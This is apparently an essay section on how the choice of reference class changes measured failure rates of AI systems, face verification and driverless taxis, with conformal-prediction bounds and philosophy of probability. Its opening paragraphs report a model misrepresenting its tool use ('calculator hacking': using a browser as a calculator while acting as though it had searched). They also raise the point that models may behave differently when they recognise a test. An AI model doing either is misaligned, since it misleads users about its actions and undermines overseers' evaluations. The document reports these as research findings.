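Conversations from actual use also differ from written tests in how often a model classifies them as tests. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from actual use. The figure for simulated conversations was close to 5.4%. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its failure rate also depends on how recognisable the inputs are as tests, and a test set can match actual use in its mix of subjects but not in this respect.

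### Where the forecasts went wrong

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but actual traffic had 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period of use as well as to those from GPT-5.2's. Let a be its failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, b its rate on replayed conversations from its own period, and c its rate in actual traffic. Then

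a / c = (a / b) · (b / c)

The fraction a/b compares results on different conversations, with everything else kept the same. The fraction b/c compares the replay with actual operation, using conversations from the same source. The errors can cancel, so if a/b were one half and b/c were two, the forecast would be exactly right although both parts were wrong.

The largest errors came more from the mismatch between replay and operation than from the change in conversations. The researchers estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect the mismatch came mainly from a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves users, which they have since addressed.

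This finding is reassuring about the change from one group of ChatGPT conversations to the next, but the two groups are neighbouring reference classes. GPT-5.2's conversations came from December and January and GPT-5.4's from March, all from the same product and after the same exclusions. The same study contains evidence that the choice of class can have a large effect, so the finding doesn't show that the effect is small in general. Moving to WildChat raised the typical error, and in six of the nine categories GPT-5.4's failure rate on challenging prompts was more than 100 times its rate in use. Even a factor of 2.5 could determine whether a model meets a limit on its failure rate.

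Li and colleagues define an input broadly enough to include the state of a software environment. Under this definition, if a search tool returns different results in the replay than it would in use, the model receives different inputs even though the user's words are identical. Some of the error in b/c may therefore come from a change of population. If the replay also used different settings for the model itself, any error this caused comes from a change to the system.

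The difference is easiest to see with coding agents, whose actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of coding sessions by OpenAI's employees and had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They then gave a third model the real and simulated continuations of a session and had it pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from the right moment, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Better imitation makes the test's inputs more like those of actual use, as choosing better conversations does.

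Traffic also changes while a model stays in service. For the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one deployment to the next. OpenAI was changing the model's instructions during those weeks, so not all of the variation comes from users. The researchers sampled from long periods for coverage, and they now think the most recent conversations might have predicted better.

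### One model on two reading tests

The more a model's failure rate varies between kinds of task, the more its overall failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two sets of reading questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of BoolQ and 55.2% of RACE-H correctly. The figures for Claude were 90.0% and 84.0%.

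The researchers then assumed three mixes of use, with RACE-H questions making up 10%, 51.7% or 90% of the tasks. The middle figure is simply the share of RACE-H in the combined data, so it reflects how many questions the makers of each set happened to write. Weighting the scores directly gives these failure rates:

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
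| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

The study's statistical method does more than take this average. It uses results on one reading set to inform the estimate for the other, and it starts from a range of prior assumptions instead of one, so each mix yields a band of possible answers. For GPT-4o, the bands for the three mixes were well apart, so uncertainty about the test results could not explain the difference between them. For Claude, the bands largely overlapped.

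The relative gap widens when a user needs many successes in a row. If tasks succeed independently, GPT-4o has about a 26% chance of completing ten tasks without an error on the mix with few RACE-H questions, and about a 0.5% chance on the mix with many.

GPT-4o's 55.2% may be a mistake. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions, yet the study's discussion places GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini on RACE-H. The discussion also ranks GPT-4o second of four models overall, but the published scores, weighted as the study weights them, would put it last. If the 55.2% is wrong, GPT-4o is less sensitive to the mix than the table suggests. The calculation would be the same for any model with scores this uneven.

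### Faces and streets

Face verification software compares two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their similarity score passes a threshold. A 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined demographic effects in 189 such algorithms. With the algorithm and threshold fixed, the false match rate (how often the software accepts photographs of two different people) often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate at which it rejected two photographs of the same person usually varied by less than a factor of three. With good-quality photographs, false matches were generally most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces.

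When rates differ this much, a small group can have a large effect on the average. Suppose an algorithm's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for most travellers and 1 in 1,000 for one group, and that impostors always use the passport of somebody from their own group. If the group makes up 1% of impostors, it accounts for about half of all false matches and roughly doubles the overall rate. If the group makes up half of impostors, the overall rate is about 50 times what it would be without the group.

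The input here is a pair of photographs, so the tester must also decide how to form pairs. Random pairing produces many comparisons that any reasonable algorithm rejects, such as a young woman with an old man. A person travelling on somebody else's passport would probably choose one with a similar face. The false match rate from random pairs can therefore be lower than the rate among impostors at border control, even if the test includes every group in the right proportion.

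The population also affects the benchmark people use to judge self-driving cars. Early comparisons set the crash rate of Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, against the average for human drivers in the same county. But the taxis distribute their miles differently across a county than its residents do. In *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), Chen and other researchers at Waymo recalculated the human crash rate by weighting each small area by its share of Waymo's miles.

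The study used over 20 million miles of Waymo's driving in three counties to adjust human crash rates for where Waymo drove. Depending on crash severity, the adjusted rate was 10% to 47% higher than the county average in San Francisco, 12% to 20% higher in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and from 7% lower to 34% higher in Los Angeles. Adjusting for time of day, which was possible only in San Francisco, changed the human rate by −2% to +16%.

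A change of this size can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose that human drivers in a county have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and that they drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A driverless taxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown and has 3.5 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 25% higher than that average. But human drivers with the fleet's mix of streets would have 4.8 crashes per million miles, so the fleet's rate is 27% lower than theirs on the same mix.

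Waymo now uses the adjustment in its published safety comparisons. A higher human benchmark benefits the company, but matching the streets would be equally justified if it had lowered the benchmark, as it did for some of the Los Angeles figures. Matching by area still leaves differences in vehicle age, trip type and the roads drivers choose within each area, and adjusting for those would give yet another human crash rate.

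## Narrowing the class down to a single input

When Waymo's researchers matched human crash rates to the streets and hours that its cars drove, they narrowed the class of journeys, and they could have narrowed it further. Reichenbach's rule is to stop at the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, objects that "reliable" is vague, that no sample size settles its meaning, and that the meaning may depend on practical concerns. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, suggests that when data are divided into categories, a typical category should contain at least about 100 examples. After 100 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. That is low enough for a spam filter that is allowed to err on 5% of messages, but too high for a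 braking system that is allowed to fail in only 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Two people with the same data can therefore choose different classes as the narrowest with reliable statistics, because they can tolerate different failure rates.

Hájek also objects that not all classes can be ranked by narrowness. The class of men over 80 kilograms and the class of dark-haired men are both narrower than the class of men, but neither is narrower than the other. The fact that each adds one property does not make them equally narrow.

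Vovk reports measurements on two overlapping groups of this kind. He trained a filter on a public collection of 4,601 messages and tested it on 1,000 of them. The filter returns a set containing "email", "spam", both or neither, and it makes an error when the set omits the true label. In one of his eight runs, the error rate was 6.1% overall, 9.3% for spam and 1.1% for messages with a high share of dollar signs. A spam message full of dollar signs belongs to both groups, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which group's error rate to use for it.

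How much we can learn about the overlap from the two rates depends on how many messages are in it. The percentages imply that about 265 of the messages had many dollar signs and that the filter made errors on 3 of them. If 200 of the 265 were spam, the error rate in the overlap would be at most 3/200, or 1.5%, and a cautious tester's assumption of 9.3% would be at least six times too high. If only 3 were spam, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

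Philosophers disagree about what to do when nobody has data on the overlap. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. He argues that if doctors know the effect of each drug alone but not how the two interact, they cannot rationally adopt any probability. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues instead that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible in such cases.

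A software tester can collect messages from the overlap and run the filter on them, an option the doctor may not have. This works for only a few properties at a time. Twenty yes-or-no properties have over a million combinations, so 30,000 tests would leave at least 97% of them untested.

### A class with one member

If a tester keeps adding properties, the class eventually contains a single input. Devanesan points out that, if determinism is true, each person's probability of a heart attack may be 0 or 1 even though 3% of the population has one. Determinism is a conjecture about the universe, but a detector such as Pai's is deterministic, so its failure rate on any single image is 0 or 1.

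Reichenbach's demand for reliable statistics usually stops the narrowing before it reaches a single case, because nobody can observe John Smith's fifty-first year a thousand times. But an engineer can run the detector once on an image and know the result of every later run on it, so even a class of one image has perfectly reliable statistics. The rule then gives a failure probability of 0 or 1.

That answer is correct, but it comes too late to be of much use. To get it, the engineer has to run the detector and compare its output with the truth, and by then she knows whether it failed. She has no statistics on an image that will be recorded tomorrow, so she must go back to a broader class and choose which one to use.

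If a language model samples its replies, a tester can measure its failure rate on a single prompt by running that prompt many times. If she runs it 1,000 times and counts 30 failures, the rate is between about 2.0% and 4.3%, at 95% confidence. This rate is probably the closest thing to a probability that belongs to a single case. The tester doesn't have to decide which other prompts resemble this one, because the reference class consists of repeated runs of the same prompt.

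The measurement applies only to prompts she already has. With 30,000 runs, she could try 100 prompts 300 times each. If one of them never failed, its failure rate would be below about 1% at the same confidence, but she would have learned little about any other prompt, including the same request in different words. Most long prompts occur only once in actual use, so the exact inputs she measured may never recur.

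### What narrower classes cost

Testing many different inputs once each gives a much better bound on the overall rate. Let a developer draw 30,000 inputs independently from the test distribution and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.01%

so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.01%. Vovk gives the general form of this bound, which also covers tests with some failures, and remarks that researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to beat. He adds that it is not conditional on the example at all. It applies to the whole distribution and to no particular part of it.

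If the 30,000 tests fall into groups of equal size and the developer wants a bound for each group, only the tests in a group count towards its bound.

| Groups | Tests per group | Bound for one group | Bounds that hold together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 300 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 9.5% | 28% |

Each bound in the third column has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so as many as five in a hundred could be wrong on average. The last column is higher because it applies the standard correction, which divides the 5% among the groups. With 100 groups, each bound must hold with 99.95% confidence, which raises the bound from 1% to 2.5%.

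The correction is more cautious than necessary when no test fails in any group. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.01%, and a group that makes up 1% of the inputs can't have a failure rate above 1% without pushing the overall rate above 0.01%, so the 1% bound holds for all 100 groups together. Bounding the groups through the overall rate loses its advantage after a few failures. With three failures in the 30,000 tests, the bound on the overall rate rises to 0.026% and the bound for every group to 2.6%, while the standard correction still gives 2.5% for the groups without a failure.

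Either way, the developer's bound rises from 0.01% to at least 1% when she asks about groups that each contain a hundredth of the inputs. To get a bound of 0.01% for each group from that group's own tests, she would need 30,000 tests per group, or three million in all.

### Why no method can guarantee a rate at every input

Statisticians have proved that no method can avoid this problem at every input by learning from similar inputs, unless it makes assumptions about where failures occur. The proofs come from research on conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single answers with sets or ranges of answers that contain the truth with a chosen probability.

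In the simplest version, a statistician measures how far the model's answer is from the truth in each of 99 cases that were not used in training. The 95th smallest of these distances becomes the margin on either side of every future answer. If the next case comes from the same population, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the margin with a probability of at least 95%. Statisticians call this guarantee distribution-free because it holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

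This is a marginal guarantee, which bounds the failure rate averaged over a whole distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. A conditional guarantee bounds the failure rate within each specified group or at each single input. The strictest kind would require the doctor's predicted ranges to be right at least 95% of the time for every possible combination of age, symptoms and family history.

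Lei and Wasserman proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) that no useful method can have this property when inputs do not recur. Vovk proved a version for both numbers and labels. Suppose a method's prediction set includes the true answer with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution. Then, at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, a prediction set for a number has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, and a prediction set for a label includes each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. With 100 labels and α = 5%, the set contains at least 95 of them on average.

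The proof for labels changes the labels in a region where the method probably has no training data. Suppose a spam filter answers with a set of labels, and in some small region of possible messages it leaves out "spam" more often than the guarantee allows. Now suppose every message in that region is spam and nothing else changes. If a message has one chance in a million of falling in the region, a training set of 30,000 messages has a 97% chance of containing none from it. The filter then has the same training data as before and gives the same answers, so it leaves out the true label too often in that region, which contradicts the guarantee. The filter can meet the guarantee only by including every label nearly all the time.

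Recurring inputs are an exception. If thousands of people send a chatbot the same one-word greeting, a method can rely on the results for that greeting alone.

A similar argument works directly for failure rates. Suppose a tester runs a fixed system once on each input in a sample, then calculates an upper bound U(x) on the failure rate at every input x. Each bound must hold with 95% confidence, whatever the pattern of failures. Now imagine a second system that is identical except that it always fails in a tiny region around x. Both systems will almost certainly give the same test results and hence the same U(x), but only a bound of 100% is correct for the second. At almost every input that never recurs, a valid U(x) must therefore be 100% at least 95% of the time, even if the system passed every test.

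Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no label at a given input. If the label is whether the system failed, this probability is the per-input failure rate. She proves that whenever no single input has positive probability, the width of these intervals has a lower limit that does not depend on the size of the test sample.

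### Every group above a certain size

A weaker guarantee would cover every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the total. An easy way to get it is to lower the overall error rate. If a method is wrong at most 0.5% of the time overall, it is wrong at most 5% of the time in any group with at least a tenth of the inputs, because even if all the errors fell in that group, the group's error rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. However, the ranges must then be wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time instead of 95%.

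Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. Let L(1 − a) be the smallest average width that someone who knew the distribution could achieve with an overall error rate of a. If no single input has positive probability, any method with the guarantee has an average width of at least

inf over c from 0 to 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαδ)

With c = 1, this is L(1 − αδ), the width for an overall error rate of αδ, as in the easy solution. Smaller values of c give even wider ranges, but the method replaces some of them at random with an empty range, which uses up the rest of its allowed errors.

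The proof depends on being able to choose any group. If inputs never recur, a list of inputs can pick out exactly the cases in which the true answer was extreme. The proof treats a huge pool of cases, some with extreme answers, as a distribution of its own. The inputs with extreme answers are a legitimate group within the pool, so the guarantee must hold for them. A much smaller sample from the pool is almost indistinguishable from a sample from the original distribution, so the ranges must also include most of the extreme answers under the original distribution and are therefore very wide.

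For a deterministic system, the counterpart of this result is simple arithmetic. If no input recurs and the system fails on a share p of the inputs, the worst group containing a share δ of them has as many failures as possible. Its failure rate is therefore p/δ, or 100% if p is at least δ. For example, a system with an overall failure rate of 0.01% has a group containing 1% of the inputs with a failure rate of 1%, and a group containing 0.01% of the inputs on which it always fails. Since p and δ determine the worst group's failure rate, a guarantee over all groups of a given size gives no information beyond the overall rate.

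A system that samples its output could have the same failure rate, say 0.01%, on every input and therefore in every group of inputs. But a test that runs each input once can't distinguish this system from a deterministic one that fails on a scattered 0.01% of inputs. The tester would have to rerun the failed inputs. The deterministic system would fail on all of them again, while the sampling system would nearly always succeed.

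These results all concern guarantees without assumptions. If similar inputs have similar failure rates, a tester can use the results for one input as evidence about its neighbours. Barber and colleagues cite methods that, under such assumptions, achieve conditional coverage as the amount of data grows without limit. The assumption is doubtful for learned systems, since a change too small for a person to notice can make some image classifiers fail, and a few misplaced spaces can change a language model's answer. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for a stated collection of groups among the weaker definitions that let researchers partially bypass the impossibility.

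### Classes that no known property divides

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed dividing a class only by properties that matter. A property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Salmon advised dividing the class by every property known to be relevant and by no others, then using the broadest class that remains undivided. He called such a class homogeneous. If a detector does equally well on weekdays and weekends, its tester should pool the days and keep the larger sample, even though weekdays alone would be a narrower class.

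If a system is deterministic, any class of inputs with both failures and successes can be divided into one subclass with a failure rate of 100% and another with a rate of 0%, so no such class is objectively homogeneous. Salmon distinguished objective homogeneity from homogeneity relative to what people know, and only the relative kind leaves classes of a useful size here. Those classes change as testers learn more, so the failure probability assigned to the same future input changes too.

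When failures are rare, it is hard to tell which properties of an input are relevant. After 30,000 tests without a failure, every group has a measured rate of zero and no property looks relevant, so a tester would put all the inputs in one class. But a group with a hundredth of the inputs would have had only about 300 tests, and its failure rate could be nearly 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group fails on 0.02% of its inputs and another on 0.01%, a tester would need about 235,000 inputs from each group, using the usual 5% significance level.

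### Can a network choose the class?

The philosopher Buchholz argues that deep neural networks overcome some instances of the reference class problem. The argument concerns predictions about individual cases, which need not be probabilities. In one example, a court needed to know how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven earlier trips. The estimate relied on the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, but the court could equally have considered all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport.

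In classical statistics, narrower classes contain fewer cases, and a model with many variables tends to fit chance patterns in its sample. Buchholz argues that some deep networks avoid these problems when they have a great deal of data. An image classifier uses the value of every pixel, which amounts to putting each image in a very narrow class, yet large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new images. The proposed explanation is that training reduces errors until the network uses every relevant feature, while the training algorithm tends toward simple solutions and gives irrelevant features little or no weight. The resulting class would be both narrow and homogeneous. Buchholz acknowledges that training can stop short of the best solution and that slight changes to an input can cause errors in some networks.

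This is a plausible account of how a network finds useful features within a population, but it assumes a population has already been chosen. The evidence that these networks predict well consists of test scores, which are averages over new cases from the same distribution as the training data. A network trained on Nigerian smugglers from one airport could find the features that best predict their loads, but it could not determine whether a court should have started with smugglers from every airport.

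An engineer could apply the argument to failure probabilities by training a second network to predict the first one's failures from a record of test inputs and results. This can work to some extent. A network that can't read a blurred sign may still detect the blur, which helps predict failure on the next image if blurred signs often lead to misses.

But the conditions that make Buchholz's argument plausible are harder to meet. A good system rarely fails. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 30,000 tests would provide only about 30 failures to learn from. Fitting the data perfectly is harmless in Buchholz's examples, but it is a drawback when the aim is to estimate a probability. If a language model fails on a certain prompt 3% of the time and the single recorded run was a success, a network that fits the record perfectly will put the failure rate for that prompt at zero. Training on many similar prompts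 could correct this, but only if the network stops fitting every outcome exactly.

The second network is itself a learned system, so its error rate also depends on the population of inputs. Suppose the first system fails on 1% of test inputs, and the second network flags 5% of inputs, including 80% of the failures. The failure rate is 16% for flagged inputs and 0.21% for the rest, which helps an operator decide which outputs to check by hand. If 1% of the inputs in use are of a new kind, on which the first system fails half the time and the second network raises no flags, the failure rate among unflagged inputs rises to 0.73%, about three and a half times the rate in the test, although neither network has changed.

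## Whether a system has one true failure probability

A software supplier may state that "this system fails once in 10,000 uses" without naming any class of uses. Hájek's distinction between two forms of the reference class problem helps clarify what could make such a statement true. The metaphysical problem is whether there is any fact about an event's probability when different classes give it different values, and the epistemological problem is which of those values people should rely on when they decide what to do.

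Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by arguing that every probability is conditional. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones by the ratio P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B). Hájek instead takes conditional probability as basic, so a probability stated without a condition is incomplete. John Smith has one probability of living to 61 given that he is an Englishman of fifty, and another given that he is an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis. The two don't conflict, because they are conditional on different things.

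This order suits learned systems. If inputs vary continuously, any exact input x usually has probability zero, so the ratio for failure given x becomes zero divided by zero. But the per-input failure rate r(x) still makes sense, because an engineer can run the system on x however unlikely x is to occur in use.

On Hájek's view, the supplier's statement is incomplete. It becomes true or false when the supplier adds a condition, such as "given a document drawn at random from the bank's mail last year". A much higher rate for the clinic's mail would then be a second fact about the same software, compatible with the first.

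A condition gives p(f, D) a single value only if it fixes the whole test distribution D. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* objects that even "a consumptive Englishman aged 50" doesn't determine a single probability, because different mortality tables give different ratios for such men. Similarly, "given use at the bank" doesn't specify whether to count one year of mail or five.

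Hájek admits that his answer does not solve the epistemological problem. A hospital considering buying the software may have true failure rates for the bank, the clinic, all existing customers and handwritten forms alone, but it cannot choose which to act on just by knowing that they are all true.

The supplier could try to avoid choosing a reference class by reporting a degree of belief. An engineer who would bet at 9,999 to 1 against a failure on the next use can give a single number without mentioning a class. Hájek argues that accounts of probability that escape the problem this way don't make clear why the number should guide anyone. If the engineer defends her odds by pointing to 30,000 tests without a failure, she is relying on a reference class after all, the population from which she drew the tests. If she has no such defence, the hospital has little reason to share her confidence.

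### The idea of a true distribution

Machine learning researchers commonly assume that the training examples and the later cases are all independent draws from one fixed "data-generating distribution". If such a distribution existed, the system's true failure probability would be its failure probability under that distribution, and a rate measured on any other distribution would be at best an approximation.

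In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions in the Social World*, Höltgen and Williamson argue that data about people have no true data-generating distribution, and that researchers shouldn't assume one even as an idealisation. They consider the most concrete reading of "true distribution", which is the complete record of a population, such as everyone in the United States over a number of years. Somebody has to choose how many years to include. When only a few people share a combination of attributes, the proportion of them who commit a crime, for example, can differ greatly between a ten-year record and a twenty-year one.

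The complete record would also be a poor target for learning. Suppose only three people in the record have a very favourable financial profile, and two of them happened to default on a loan. According to the record, the probability of default for this profile is two thirds. A lender would be foolish to refuse the next such applicant on that basis, because the lender needs a pattern that holds across many similar people.

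To illustrate how much depends on the population, Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict people's incomes from US census data. One model in each pair learned from 2017 data and the other from 2014 to 2017 data, and they compared the two on people surveyed in 2018. In the four largest states, around 10% of the predictions of carefully tuned models differed by "at least 10%" between the two, although the two were about equally accurate. They do not specify whether the 10% difference is in percentage points or relative terms.

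This result is hard to interpret because the second model in each pair had both older data and about four times as much data. Flexible models also disagree for reasons unrelated to the population. Höltgen and Williamson cite work in which equally accurate models of the same type commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points in their predictions for individual people. Comparing models trained on small and large samples from a single year would show how much of the disagreement to attribute to the years. The choice of training years barely changed the error rate in 2018, which is the closest thing in this experiment to a failure rate.

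Another of their experiments bears more directly on failure probabilities because it keeps each model fixed. They trained models on 2014 data and tested them on each later year. Accuracy fell every year, so each model had a different failure rate in each year. If the distribution itself shifted, as a defender of true distributions can reply, then the true failure probability must be specified for a period, and Höltgen and Williamson ask why that period should be a year rather than a day or a second.

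They accept that the assumption is a useful idealisation for stable processes such as gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators, and that many languages may be stable enough to make it harmless in language modelling. But the stability of English does little to justify the assumption for a chatbot's failure rate, because what people ask a chatbot to do can change quickly. Such changes may account for some of the week-to-week variation in misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT traffic.

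A computer-generated test is a clearer exception. If an engineer writes a simulator that produces fog in 30% of its images, a data-generating distribution certainly exists, because she wrote it. The detector's failure probability on those images is then a mathematical fact, but it applies only to them, and an airport with more fog would need a different simulator.

Some philosophers still hope to derive objective probabilities from physics. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, defines them as typical long-run frequencies, which the laws of physics produce from almost all possible initial conditions of the universe. If this succeeds, the share of foggy images at the coastal airport might have an objective long-run value, but somebody would still have to specify that the long run consists of images from this airport and this camera. Hubert also agrees with von Mises that a scientific concept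 of probability need not cover everything people call probable. Von Mises excluded the probability of winning a battle, for example. A buyer's first year with a new system may also fall outside the concept, if it resembles a battle more than a series of coin tosses.

### Learning from a finite population

One reason to assume a true distribution is that the standard proofs in learning theory use it to explain why a low error rate in training usually means a low error rate later. Höltgen and Williamson prove a version of this result that needs only a finite population.

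Take a collection of l + k cases, each with a yes-or-no label. Draw l of them for training and leave the other k. A learning algorithm then picks a rule α from a set Λ of available rules. Let v(α) be the rule's error rate on the l training cases and u′(α) its error rate on the k remaining ones. The flexibility of Λ enters through its VC dimension, h, which is the largest number of cases that the rules in Λ can label in every possible way. If k ≥ l > 2/ε, then

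share of draws with |u′(α) − v(α)| > ε for some α in Λ < 9 · [(2l)^h / h!] · exp(−ε²l/4)

In words, if the training set is large enough relative to how flexible the rules are, then in all but a tiny share of the possible draws, every available rule has nearly the same error rate on the training cases as on the rest. The left-hand side is a count of draws, with no assumption about how probable each draw is. The right-hand side is the same as in Vladimir Vapnik's classical theorem, which uses a true distribution.

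For a system that is already fixed, there is only one rule, and a simpler bound by Wassily Hoeffding is enough. If a tester draws n cases from a finite population, the measured failure rate differs from the population's rate by ε or more in at most 2 · exp(−2nε²) of the possible draws. With n = 26,400 and ε = 0.012, the bound is about one in a thousand, the same figure that Pai gives for independent images. So the airport teams could sample from an actual archive instead of a hypothetical distribution of all images, and they wouldn't need any more images.

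The tester must still decide which cases belong to the population and whether the ones she has resemble a random draw from it. Suppose the bank is about to take over the clinic's paperwork. The population consists of the 20,000 documents the bank received this year, 1% of them handwritten, and the 20,000 it will receive next year, half of them handwritten. Reader A fails on 0.18% of this year's documents and 4.05% of next year's, or 2.1% overall. Fewer than one in a million of the possible draws of 20,000 documents would give a failure rate as far from 2.1% as 0.18% is. This year's documents are one of those rare draws, and the tester gets 0.18% because they are the only documents that exist so far.

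The finite version improves on talk of a true distribution, because "all the bank's mail from this year and next" is a population that people can examine and dispute. If the bank's managers expect the takeover to change the mail, they can object to the test before relying on it. But they could draw up many other lists of documents, each with its own failure rate, and the theorem holds for all of them.

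More data can settle some disagreements within a population. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. They reason that if two forecasters disagree substantially about a large group of cases, the outcomes will show that at least one is wrong. Höltgen and Williamson object that this approach assumes an endless supply of draws from one fixed distribution, which already contains true probabilities. Even an endless supply would not reconcile the two airport teams, because their figures concern different populations.

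### Failure as a disposition of the system

Karl Popper proposed that probabilities are physical properties, or propensities, of the conditions that produce an event. A language model's per-input failure rate fits this description well. Given a prompt x, the model's parameters and sampling settings determine the probability π(y | x) of every possible reply y. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the judging procedure counts the reply as a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Then

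r(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · J(x, y)

The formula doesn't depend on who uses the model or how often anyone sends this prompt. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is one of the cases where Höltgen and Williamson accept the idealisation of a fixed distribution. Once the judge is fixed, r(x) is as much a property of the model as fragility is of a glass. For a deterministic detector, the corresponding property is the set of images it gets wrong.

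However, this disposition has a separate value for every input, so it is a function rather than a single number. Getting a single number requires averaging the values, with weights that depend on the users and their circumstances. Similarly, a glass has a definite tendency to break at each level of force, but its chance of breaking this year depends on how people handle it.

The failure probability p(f, D) is the same for every distribution D exactly when r(x) is the same for every input. If r(x) always equals c, then p(f, D) = c, since the weights add up to one. Conversely, if p(f, D) is the same for every distribution, it is the same for distributions that put all their weight on a single input, so r(x) cannot vary. A device that fails only through a random hardware fault, which affects one use in 10,000 regardless of the input, would justify the supplier's statement as it stands, but learned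 systems rarely fail at the same rate on every input.

A coin seems to have one probability of landing heads, although how it lands also depends on its inputs. Hubert explains how the range account of probability deals with this. The coin's speed and spin at release determine whether it lands as it started or turned over. On a chart of speed against spin, the throws that produce these two outcomes form alternating bands of roughly equal area. To get a probability of one half, the theorist must add a probability density over the throws. Hubert regards justifying this density as one of the account's main problems, because the justification must not rely on probabilities that the account was supposed to explain.

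This gap in the theory has little practical effect for a coin, because the bands are so narrow that almost any smooth density of inputs gives a probability of about one half. The failures of a learned system are much less evenly spread. Reader A's failures are concentrated in handwriting and the detector's in poor weather, so an ordinary change in the mix of inputs changes the failure probability considerably.

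A defender of propensities might get a single number by attributing the propensity to the whole arrangement at the coastal airport, including the camera, the taxi routes and the weather. But propensities belong to conditions that can recur, and somebody must decide what counts as a recurrence, such as any other year at this airport or only one with as much fog. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* points out that descriptions of such conditions always ignore some of the background, and Hájek argues that propensity theories have a reference class problem of their own. The number would also describe the airport as much as the detector, since the propensity would fall if the airline moved the same aircraft to the desert without changing the software.

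### Choosing a method for a purpose

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Such a method reduces a situation to an abstraction, which keeps some facts and drops the rest, and applies a predictor that turns the abstraction into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably treated her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the frequency for such women. Höltgen thinks it was correct to call this her risk, as long as everyone understands that another method could have given a different number.

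Probabilities are useful, on this account, because they help people predict how many events will occur. Predictions p₁, …, p_d for events with outcomes y₁, …, y_d, each 1 or 0, are calibrated if

p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d

Suppose the coastal airport expects 100,000 images of signs next year. One method, which doesn't account for weather, assigns every image an 11% chance of a miss. Another assigns 2% to clear images and 20% to poor ones. If the detector misses 1,000 signs in the 50,000 clear images and 10,000 in the 50,000 poor ones, both methods correctly predict 11,000 misses in total. On the poor images alone, the first method predicts 5,500 misses, just over half the real number.

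The airline can plan its budget with either method if every miss costs the same. But if a miss costs 1 unit in clear weather and 10 in poor weather, the total cost is 101,000 units, and the method that ignores the weather predicts only 60,500. Höltgen proves that predictions calibrated on every set of events with equal utility give the correct total utility. So the airline's costs determine which sets its predictions need to be calibrated on.

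From this he concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets, and people can choose a method that should be calibrated on the sets they care about. This fits Hájek's answer to the metaphysical problem, since neither philosopher expects to find one true probability. His view also explains why an airline, a pilot and an insurer can reasonably use different failure probabilities for the same detector.

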